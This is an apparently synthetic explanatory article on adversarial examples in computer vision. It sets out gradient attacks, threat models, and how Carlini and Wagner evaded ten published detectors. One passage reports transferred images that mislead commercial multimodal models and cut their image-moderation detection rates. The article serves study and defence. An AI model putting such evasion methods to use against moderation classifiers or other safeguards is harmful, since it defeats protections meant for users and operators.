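# Adversarial robustness in computer vision: outlier detection and robust training

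## Adversarial images and the two main defences

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. In computer vision, where the input is an image, a change to the pixel values that no person would notice, or a pattern printed on a shirt or a car, can make a model name the wrong object or miss it. An input altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Most work on defences falls into two families. Outlier detection rejects suspicious inputs before anyone relies on the model's answer. Robust training changes the model itself so that it answers correctly despite the alterations.

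*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) points out that adversarial images matter because an attacker might exploit them and because they suggest that the models are fragile in general. The second reason applies even without an attacker. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it quickly.

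### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue. These are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. An image of 32 × 32 pixels therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set.

In a neural network, that function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers called weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. Training sets the weights using a loss function, which measures how wrong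 the answer is for a labelled image. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is its slope with respect to each weight. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times.

Attackers apply the same calculation to the image. They hold the weights fixed, compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and nudge the pixels in the direction that increases the loss.

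Research in this field often uses three public image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane and truck. The most used version of ImageNet contains more than a million images in 1,000 categories, and these are closer to ordinary photographs.

### How researchers found the problem

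People were fooling learned classifiers well before deep learning. Serban and colleagues trace the research back to 2004, when two groups got past spam filters by changing the text of emails. In 2013, two other groups independently showed that gradients make such attacks easy to compute.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Starting from an image of a 3, they changed the pixels step by step in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for "3". They pulled the image back whenever the total change passed a preset limit of 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, or about six per pixel on average. The classifier reliably classified the result as a 7, although the image only weakly resembled one.

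The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who studied deep networks. They searched for the smallest change r, measured by its Euclidean length, that made a network f give an image x a label l of their choosing:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1

They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich" even though the alterations were nearly invisible. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, but the network still got 51% of the digits right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable.

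### Budgets and threat models

Researchers must define "small change" before they can test a defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every defence should come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Without one, they argue, no experiment could disprove the claim that the defence works.

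The attacker may want any wrong answer at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). What the attacker may change is usually a matter of a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest distance allowed between the original image x and the altered image x′. Two distances dominate:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value: max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

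An L∞ budget of 8/255, a standard choice for CIFAR-10, lets each colour value change by at most eight of its 255 steps, but all 3,072 values may change at once. An L2 budget instead limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74.

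These budgets are more convenient than realistic. An adversarial patch (a visible pattern confined to one area) changes a few pixels by far more than an L∞ limit would allow. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that robustness within a budget does not imply robustness in the real world, but they defend using budgets because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

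The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most send in images and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Serious tests assume white-box access because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret, since methods leak. The attacker in such a test therefore knows both the model and the defence, and builds an adaptive attack, one designed against that specific defence. This takes skilled manual work, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that it cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all the defences they examined.

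### Two standard attacks

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, θ is the weights, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack takes one gradient calculation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

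FGSM treats the slope at the original image as if it held over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and measuring the slope afresh at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. Π projects the image back to the nearest one within the budget, which for L∞ means clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can restart it from other points and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also used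 PGD during training to generate the examples a network learns from. A third common attack, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the L2 distance and works directly on the logits.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a linear model separates dogs from cats by multiplying each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A positive total means "dog". The attacker has an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

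To push the score down, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative weight. Each move shifts the score by only 0.031 × 0.01, or about 0.0003. But all 3,072 shifts point the same way, and together they come to

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

An image with a dog score of +0.5 ends up at −0.46, which is classified as a cat. (The sum ignores the fact that fully dark pixels can't get darker and fully bright ones can't get brighter.) If the signs are random instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is (8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore shift the score about 55 times as far with the same budget. That ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image and reaches about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

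Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general form and tested it on a linear model that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on normal digits to 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. They also found that training a neural network on images with random noise of ±ε added hardly made it more robust. The network still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

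They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks, too, behave almost linearly. This proposal has held up less well. A typical network is made up of many linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, and that the path towards the adversarial example crossed significantly more creases than a path in a random direction. The worked example therefore explains how thousands of invisible changes can combine and why a single gradient is a useful guide, but it is not a full account of deep networks. The extra creases may also be part of why PGD, which repeatedly recomputes the gradient, beats FGSM.

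### Transfer between models

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, which is called transfer. An attacker without access to a model's weights can therefore train or download a substitute model, run a gradient-based white-box attack on it, and submit the resulting images to the target.

Szegedy and colleagues measured this transfer between networks on MNIST. Images made to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in a second network with half as many units in each hidden layer, while random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors there. Images made to fool the second network caused only a 6.6% error rate in the first. In an experiment on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues trained substitute models on just 100 files and evaded the real detectors nearly as often as they did with full knowledge of them.

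Transfer still works on the large commercial models of 2026 that accept both images and text. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), images built using publicly available CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, misled closed systems. Given a synthetic portrait of a woman and an altered copy, Claude Opus 4.6 firmly identified them as two different people. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are selected cases, but *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) gives rates for image moderation, where the model should flag unsafe pictures. The attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

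### How to score a defence

Researchers evaluate robust training with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every attack anyone has tried within the budget.

The phrase "anyone has tried" matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues tested one robustly trained CIFAR-10 network under a fixed L∞ budget of 8/255, and its accuracy depended heavily on the attack:

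| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a robustly trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Someone who had run only the weakest of these attacks could have reported a nearly invulnerable model. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. To make results comparable, the public leaderboard RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and lists a lower figure when someone finds an adaptive attack that does better. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top entry in April 2026 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, while an ordinary network on the same list had 94.78% and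 0%.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer for a given image, whatever the attack. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. One RobustBench entry has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The trade-off is a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Carlini and colleagues stress that these proofs cover only the images that have been checked and give no guarantee for new ones.

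Outlier detectors are measured by their detection rate, the share of adversarial examples they reject, and their false positive rate, the share of normal images they reject by mistake. A detector gives each input a score and rejects everything past a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more adversarial examples also rejects more normal images, so a ROC curve, which plots the two rates across all thresholds, is more informative than any single point on it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) found that two early detectors could reach a 70% detection rate on CIFAR-10 only with a 40% false positive rate. If 10 images in a batch of 10,000 were attacks, a detector with those rates would catch seven of them and reject about 4,000 normal images.

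Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines robustness for a system that combines a classifier with a detector. The system is robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within the budget, either gives the right label or rejects it. Rejecting the clean version counts as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

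### Wrong labels, rejected inputs and missing objects

Most of these measures were designed with wrong labels in mind, such as when a model answers "cat" for a picture of a dog. That is a bad outcome, but the answer is recorded with the image, so anyone who compares the two can see the mistake.

What happens to a rejected input depends on the system around the model. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, mostly made by attackers who had cropped, masked or blurred images. If the software just drops rejected images instead, genuine but unusual ones disappear along with the attacks. Measured accuracy can even rise as a result. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and a filter discards 60 of the 100 it gets wrong, accuracy on the remaining 940 is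 almost 96%, but the analysis loses whatever was in the 60 discarded images.

The third outcome concerns object detectors, models that list the objects in an image with a box, a class and a confidence for each. Detectors normally leave out boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, so an attacker can hide a car by pushing its confidence below that threshold, without making it look like something else. NIST notes that this is harder than fooling a classifier because the attack has to succeed across many boxes of different sizes. The idea is as old as the term "adversarial example". In one of their first tests, Szegedy and colleagues made imperceptible changes to images of cars, and a yes-or-no car recogniser no longer recognised them.

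Silent removal here means any case in which an object is present in the input but missing from the output or the retained data, and nothing signals the loss. A missed car can always be a silent removal, because the system returns the same empty list for an empty road and for a road with a hidden car. A rejected image can be one when nobody reviews or counts the rejections. A reviewer cannot detect either loss from the system's output alone, and has to compare it with a separate record of what was there, such as the raw images, data from a second sensor or an account from someone at the scene.

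## Ten detectors tested in 2017

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make a classifier label adversarial images correctly, and several research groups had turned to detecting them instead. Carlini and Wagner tried to evade the ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose this approach. An attacker who knew how a detector worked could evade any of the ten, though two of them forced the attacker to change the image considerably more.

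### Why adversarial images might be outliers

The designers shared the hypothesis that an adversarial image, even if it looks normal to a person, is a statistical outlier compared with the images the classifier learned from. The most explicit argument for this is in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017). An altered picture of a 3 is still a picture of a 3, but the classifier mislabels it. If altered 3s followed the same distribution as the 3s in the training set, the classifier would label them correctly, so they must follow a different distribution. A suitable statistical test can tell any two distributions apart if it has enough examples.

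This argument shows that some difference must exist, but the difference may be too small to detect from a single image. The argument also treats adversarial images as a fixed population, when an attacker can choose, from many alterations of the same picture, one that scores as normal.

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) started from the view that natural images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible lists of pixel values. Moving along the surface changes what a picture shows. An adversarial change leaves the content alone, so they reasoned that it must push the image off the surface.

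A detector can't recover the right label, but Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, pointed out that a warning is often enough in practice. A face recognition system could have a person check someone's identity, and a partly autonomous machine could hand over control. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, argued that a classifier should give no label when an input lies far from anything in its training data, because its predictions there are unreliable.

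### The attack and the three attackers

Carlini and Wagner had already published the attack they used. It looks for an image x′ close to the original x that the classifier assigns to a wrong class t of the attacker's choosing:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and the inner difference is the strongest other class's lead over t. If the attacker wants "truck" and the logits are 7 for cat and 3 for truck, the loss is 4. Gradient descent lowers it by changing the pixels so that the truck logit rises and the cat logit falls. The difference turns negative once truck is ahead, and κ sets how large truck's lead must be before the attack stops. With κ = 0 any lead is enough, while κ = 10 requires a lead of 10, which takes a larger change to the image but makes it more likely to fool other models too.

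The constant c balances the two goals. If it is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its correct label, while too large a value changes the image more than necessary. The attack finds a good value by binary search. This works because logits stay within a fairly narrow range. Probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, in which case no single value of c suits the whole search.

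Carlini and Wagner tested the schemes against three attackers:

- The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to the detector as well as the classifier, and searches for an image that fools both.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute and relies on transfer.

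A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attacker's images has failed already, so the harder tests only matter for detectors that pass the first.

The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with unprotected classifiers that were 99.4% and 91.5% accurate. The attacker always succeeded in the end, so the useful measure is distortion, the researchers' term for the average L2 distance between the original and altered images. Distortion was 2.05 against an unprotected MNIST network, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 19 of the 255 grey levels. It was 0.169 against an unprotected CIFAR-10 network, or less than one level per colour value.

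### Second networks

Three schemes trained a neural network to recognise adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues built the detector into the classifier. They trained an ordinary network, generated adversarial examples against it, then trained a new network with one extra class for those examples. In their own MNIST tests, the new network detected more than 99% of FGSM images and 84% of images from JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of normal digits as adversarial. But a network trained only on FGSM images detected fewer than 10% of the JSMA ones. Gong, Wang and Ku left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to classify images as normal or adversarial.

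Both schemes did well on MNIST against the zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner trained them on examples from their own attack, and the schemes then caught about 98% of new examples. On CIFAR-10, both had the 40% false positive rate described earlier.

The perfect-knowledge attacker beat both schemes every time. For the outlier class this took no new method, because the defended network is simply a classifier with eleven classes, and the standard attack works on it directly. It needed 10% more distortion. Gong's scheme has two networks to fool, so Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function. The ten ordinary classes keep their logits Z_F(x)ᵢ, and an eleventh class gets the score

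(Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

where Z_D(x) is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. If the highest ordinary logit is 8 and the detector's output is +0.5, the eleventh class scores 12 and wins. If the output is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. An image that this combined function classifies as a truck therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector. The attack needed about 13% more distortion than with no detector.

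Keeping the parameters secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner split the training data equally between an attacker and a defender, and the attacker built images against a copy of the outlier-class network. The images fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, the same rate as with no defence, and needed 4% more distortion.

Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector to a middle layer of the classifier, so that it takes the classifier's internal features as input instead of the pixels. They were unusually careful and built their own attack to fool both networks at once. With the right balance between the two goals, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's to nearly 50%, the rate expected from guessing. They then retrained the detector on new examples of the attack generated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% whatever the balance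 between the two goals.

Carlini and Wagner found this detector hard to train. Their best version caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but only 81% of those from their own attack, with a 28% false positive rate. The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it with 34% more distortion, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner describe training the detector on a fixed set of examples, so these figures don't cover the hardened version. The 70% figure for that version is not strong evidence of robustness, since it comes from one fairly simple attack that could change each colour value by at most 1 in 255.

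Researchers still build detectors of this kind. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes one for particle physics that was trained on simulated collisions and flagged some real collision data as adversarial.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, called components, in which a set of images varies and ranks them from most variation to least. In a set of digits, the first few components capture broad differences in shape, while the last few capture almost no variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, noticed that adversarial images had unusually large values on the last components. Their detector rescales each component by its normal spread and measures how much the values on the last ones vary.

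The detector appeared to work very well. In random pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, the adversarial image had the higher score 100% of the time for FGSM on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a multi-step attack, the figure was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Every FGSM image on MNIST lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average clean image. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade the detector by restricting the attack to images with normal scores. The restricted attack found no adversarial images on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

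Carlini and Wagner traced the figure of 10 billion standard deviations to a quirk of MNIST. The makers of the dataset centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly black. The last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the total variation. The detector divides by this tiny spread, so even a trace of grey in the border produces an enormous score. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border alone. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and there Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural images and those from their attack, which was stronger than the one behind the 92.8% figure.

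Li and Li had independently found a similar weakness. A detector based on the last components of a hidden layer separated adversarial from normal images with more than 99% accuracy. They dropped it because those components hardly affect the classifier's answer, so an attacker who knew about the detector could erase the traces without weakening the attack.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal fed the classifier only the first few components, so that changes to the others would have no effect. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks. The most robust kept 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same kind of network with all 784. But these networks were fully connected, and an unprotected convolutional network, the standard type for images, was both more accurate and harder to fool than the best of them. Limiting a convolutional network to the first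 components made it no more robust. Images made to fool the limited networks also leave the last components unchanged, so they pass Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

Li and Li's published scheme computes PCA and other simple statistics on the output of each convolutional layer and passes them to a chain of linear classifiers. Its accuracy was about 91% on VGG-16, a large ImageNet network. Li and Li expected it to resist gradient attacks because its statistics have no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner didn't need to test this, because the first stage performed poorly even after training on images from their attack. It caught only 62% of new attack images on MNIST, with a 37% false positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a 40% false positive rate.

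Carlini and Wagner also reported false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole chain, but these may overstate the rates of Li and Li's design. Carlini and Wagner describe a chain that rejects an image if any stage flags it, so false alarms accumulate. In Li and Li's description, a flagged image moves on to the next stage and is accepted as soon as one stage passes it, so false alarms become rarer. Carlini and Wagner also didn't test the scheme on ImageNet, for which Li and Li had built it.

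### Testing a whole batch

Grosse and colleagues also tested their hypothesis directly with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how far apart two batches of images are. To judge whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, the test shuffles the batches together, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a distance as large as the real one. The test detected the difference in all 200 trials with 50 FGSM images from MNIST, but it needed 100 JSMA images. It failed even with 500 images from an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average.

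The last result suggested that subtler attacks might evade the test, and Carlini and Wagner's own attack did. The test found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images, or even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The two distributions may still differ, as the original argument requires, but a defender can't use a difference that 10,000 examples don't reveal. A batch test also can't identify which image in the batch was altered. Serban and colleagues considered the number of examples it needs a serious limitation. Grosse and colleagues themselves presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, with the outlier class as the actual defence.

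### The density score

Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that scores one image at a time, without needing any adversarial examples to compute the score. It uses kernel density estimation, a standard way to measure how crowded the data are around a point. Let h(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer for image x, let t be the label the network gives x, and let X_t be the training images with that label. The score is

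KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over every s in X_t

Each term compares x with one training image. It equals 1 if the two have identical features and falls towards 0 as the distance between their features grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. The detector rejects x if the score is below a threshold τ.

As an example, suppose the hidden layer has just two units, σ is 1, and the training set contains three cats, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The threshold is 0.1. The network labels all of the following images "cat":

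| Image | h(x) | Squared distances to the three cats | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal cat | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.61 | accepted |
| A dog altered to fool the classifier | (2, 2) | 8, 5, 5 | 0.005 | rejected |
| The same dog, altered further to fool the detector | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.85, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.53 | accepted |

To get from the second row to the third, the attacker adds a term to the objective:

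minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_det(x′) )

ℓ_det(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m , 0 )

Here m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The new term is positive when the image looks less normal than the median training image, and zero otherwise. In the example, m is 0.69. The first altered dog has −log KDE = 5.38, so its penalty is 4.69. The second has 0.64, which is below m, so it has no penalty. The formula for the score is smooth, so the attacker can compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, as with the classifier.

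Carlini and Wagner ran this attack on MNIST in two stages, first fooling the classifier and then adjusting the image until the detector accepted it. The attack worked, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. An attacker with only 5% of the training set, none of which the defender had used, did equally well.

No such attack was necessary on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases the adversarial image already had a higher density score than the original, so the detector rated it as more normal. This happens because the detector compares the image with the class that the network has wrongly assigned, and an attack moves the image's features towards that class. Feinman and colleagues had themselves seen the score for the wrong class rise as an attack progressed.

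In their own CIFAR-10 tests, by contrast, the density score had fallen for 92.4% of the images they attacked. They had used a different network and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible, whereas the later test minimised L2 distance. So whether an adversarial image looked like an outlier depended on how it was made.

### Randomisation and blurring

The detector that held up best was also from Feinman and colleagues. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. The detector leaves dropout on after training, runs the same image through the network many times, and measures how much the answers vary:

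U(x) = (average of ‖F(x)‖²) − ‖average of F(x)‖²

F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. The method assumes that a natural image should get the same label whichever units are off, while an adversarial image depends on details of the full network, so its label should change between runs.

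With 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1%. It caught 75% of images from the zero-knowledge Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It was the only one of the ten that did better on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, than on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked this detector by merging it with the classifier into one function, as they had done with Gong's scheme. It still caught 60% of the images, which made it look fairly robust, but the attack was at fault. U is computed from probabilities, which vary too widely for any one value of c to work. So instead of trying to lower U directly, they drew several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for one image that all the copies would assign to the target class. An image that fools enough random copies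 will probably fool the next one too, in which case the answers no longer vary.

This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Average distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST, again close to visible, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Fooling copies the attacker hasn't seen is much like fooling a model the attacker can't access, so the defence made an attack with full knowledge almost as hard as a transfer attack. Carlini and Wagner said this defence was the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

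The tenth scheme replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Li and Li used it to repair images that their detector had already flagged, not to detect them, and it raised the network's top-five accuracy on those images from almost zero to 73%. Blurring also undid 80% of the zero-knowledge attacker's images when the attack had stopped as soon as the network chose the wrong class. But averaging is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer, and when Carlini and Wagner included that layer in the network they were attacking, the attack needed no more distortion than before.

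### What the detectors achieved

The table compares the average distortion that the perfect-knowledge attacker needed. With no detector, the MNIST figure is 2.05.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | 2.26 | under 5% more than with no detector |
| Separate second network | 2.31 | under 5% more than with no detector |
| Second network on a middle layer | – | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
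| Blurring | no increase | – |
| Density score | 3.81 | detector fails without a special attack |
| Dropout | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times as much |

On MNIST, two detectors nearly doubled the change that an attacker had to make. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the density score works there because it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works well on simple digits. On CIFAR-10, only dropout substantially increased the change required, and even a distortion of 1.1 is invisible, equivalent to changing each colour value by about five of 255 levels.

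Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from normal ones. The evidence is good for the properties the detectors' designers had measured, since each was either missing on CIFAR-10 or disappeared once an attacker targeted it. But the failure of these ten detectors doesn't prove that every detector must fail. Researchers have since built more elaborate detectors that measure distance in feature space, and a theoretical explanation for the difficulty came only in 2022.

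The tests also have gaps. Feinman and colleagues had designed the density and dropout scores to work together, because each covers cases that the other misses. On CIFAR-10, an attack that continued well past the point of misclassification raised the dropout uncertainty for only 4% of images but lowered the density score for almost 99%. Carlini and Wagner broke the two scores separately and didn't test the combined detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel had warned that future attacks might bypass each of their detectors, and recommended using several at once so that an attacker would have to make more conspicuous changes. Carlini and Wagner also had to rebuild seven of the ten schemes themselves, because no public code was available even after they contacted the designers.

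Two of the original arguments for detection still have some force against a careless attacker. Metzen and colleagues argued that an attacker can often see a classifier's answers but rarely a detector's, which operators use only internally. Grosse and colleagues conceded in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, but noted that these take more computation. Both arguments are much weaker against an attacker who knows the type of detector, because the limited-knowledge attacks reached success rates of 98% against the outlier class, the middle-layer network and dropout.

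Carlini and Wagner asked designers of future detectors to test against strong iterative attacks, including adaptive ones, to use datasets besides MNIST, and to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

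## Defences that passed weak tests and failed strong ones

Li and Li expected their detector to resist gradient attacks because its statistics have no usable gradient. Many later defences had the same property, often without their designers noticing. Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence makes the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples but does not remove the examples themselves. A test that relies on those gradients therefore gives a high robust accuracy, which an attacker can lower by searching in another way.

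*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways a defence can mask its gradients and showed how to attack each one.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Suppose a model takes a single pixel value x, rounds it to the nearest tenth, and computes the score 20 × (rounded value) − 9. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". If x is 0.465, the rounded value is 0.5, the score is +1, and the model outputs "dog". Moving x by 0.001 in either direction doesn't change the score, so the slope is zero and FGSM would leave the image unchanged. Yet lowering x by 0.02, to 0.445, makes the rounded value 0.4, the score −1, and the output "cat". This change is well within the usual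 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. It first runs forward from the pixels to the loss, then works backward and multiplies the slopes of all the steps. BPDA keeps the real rounding step in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that gives similar results. A rounded value is close to the original, so the simplest replacement is to leave x unchanged, which has a slope of 1. The attacker now gets a slope of 20 × 1 = 20 and lowers x by 0.01 at a time:

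| Step | x | Rounded value | Score | True slope | Slope with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.465 | 0.5 | +1 (dog) | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.5 | +1 (dog) | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.4 | −1 (cat) | 0 | 20 |

These slopes are only approximately right, so the attack may need more steps than usual. The rounding must stay in the forward pass, because otherwise the attacker is attacking a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. An attacker can also compare the scores at two nearby points instead of using gradients. In the example, x + 0.02 scores +1 and x − 0.02 scores −1, which shows that the attacker should lower x.

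Random gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random each time they run. The slope differs between runs, and a single run may point the wrong way. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the slope over many runs:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Each tᵢ is one random draw of the transformation. If a pixel's slope is +5 in 60% of runs and −5 in the other 40%, averaging 100 runs raises the chance of getting the right sign from 60% to about 97%. Carlini and Wagner had used much the same idea against the dropout detector.

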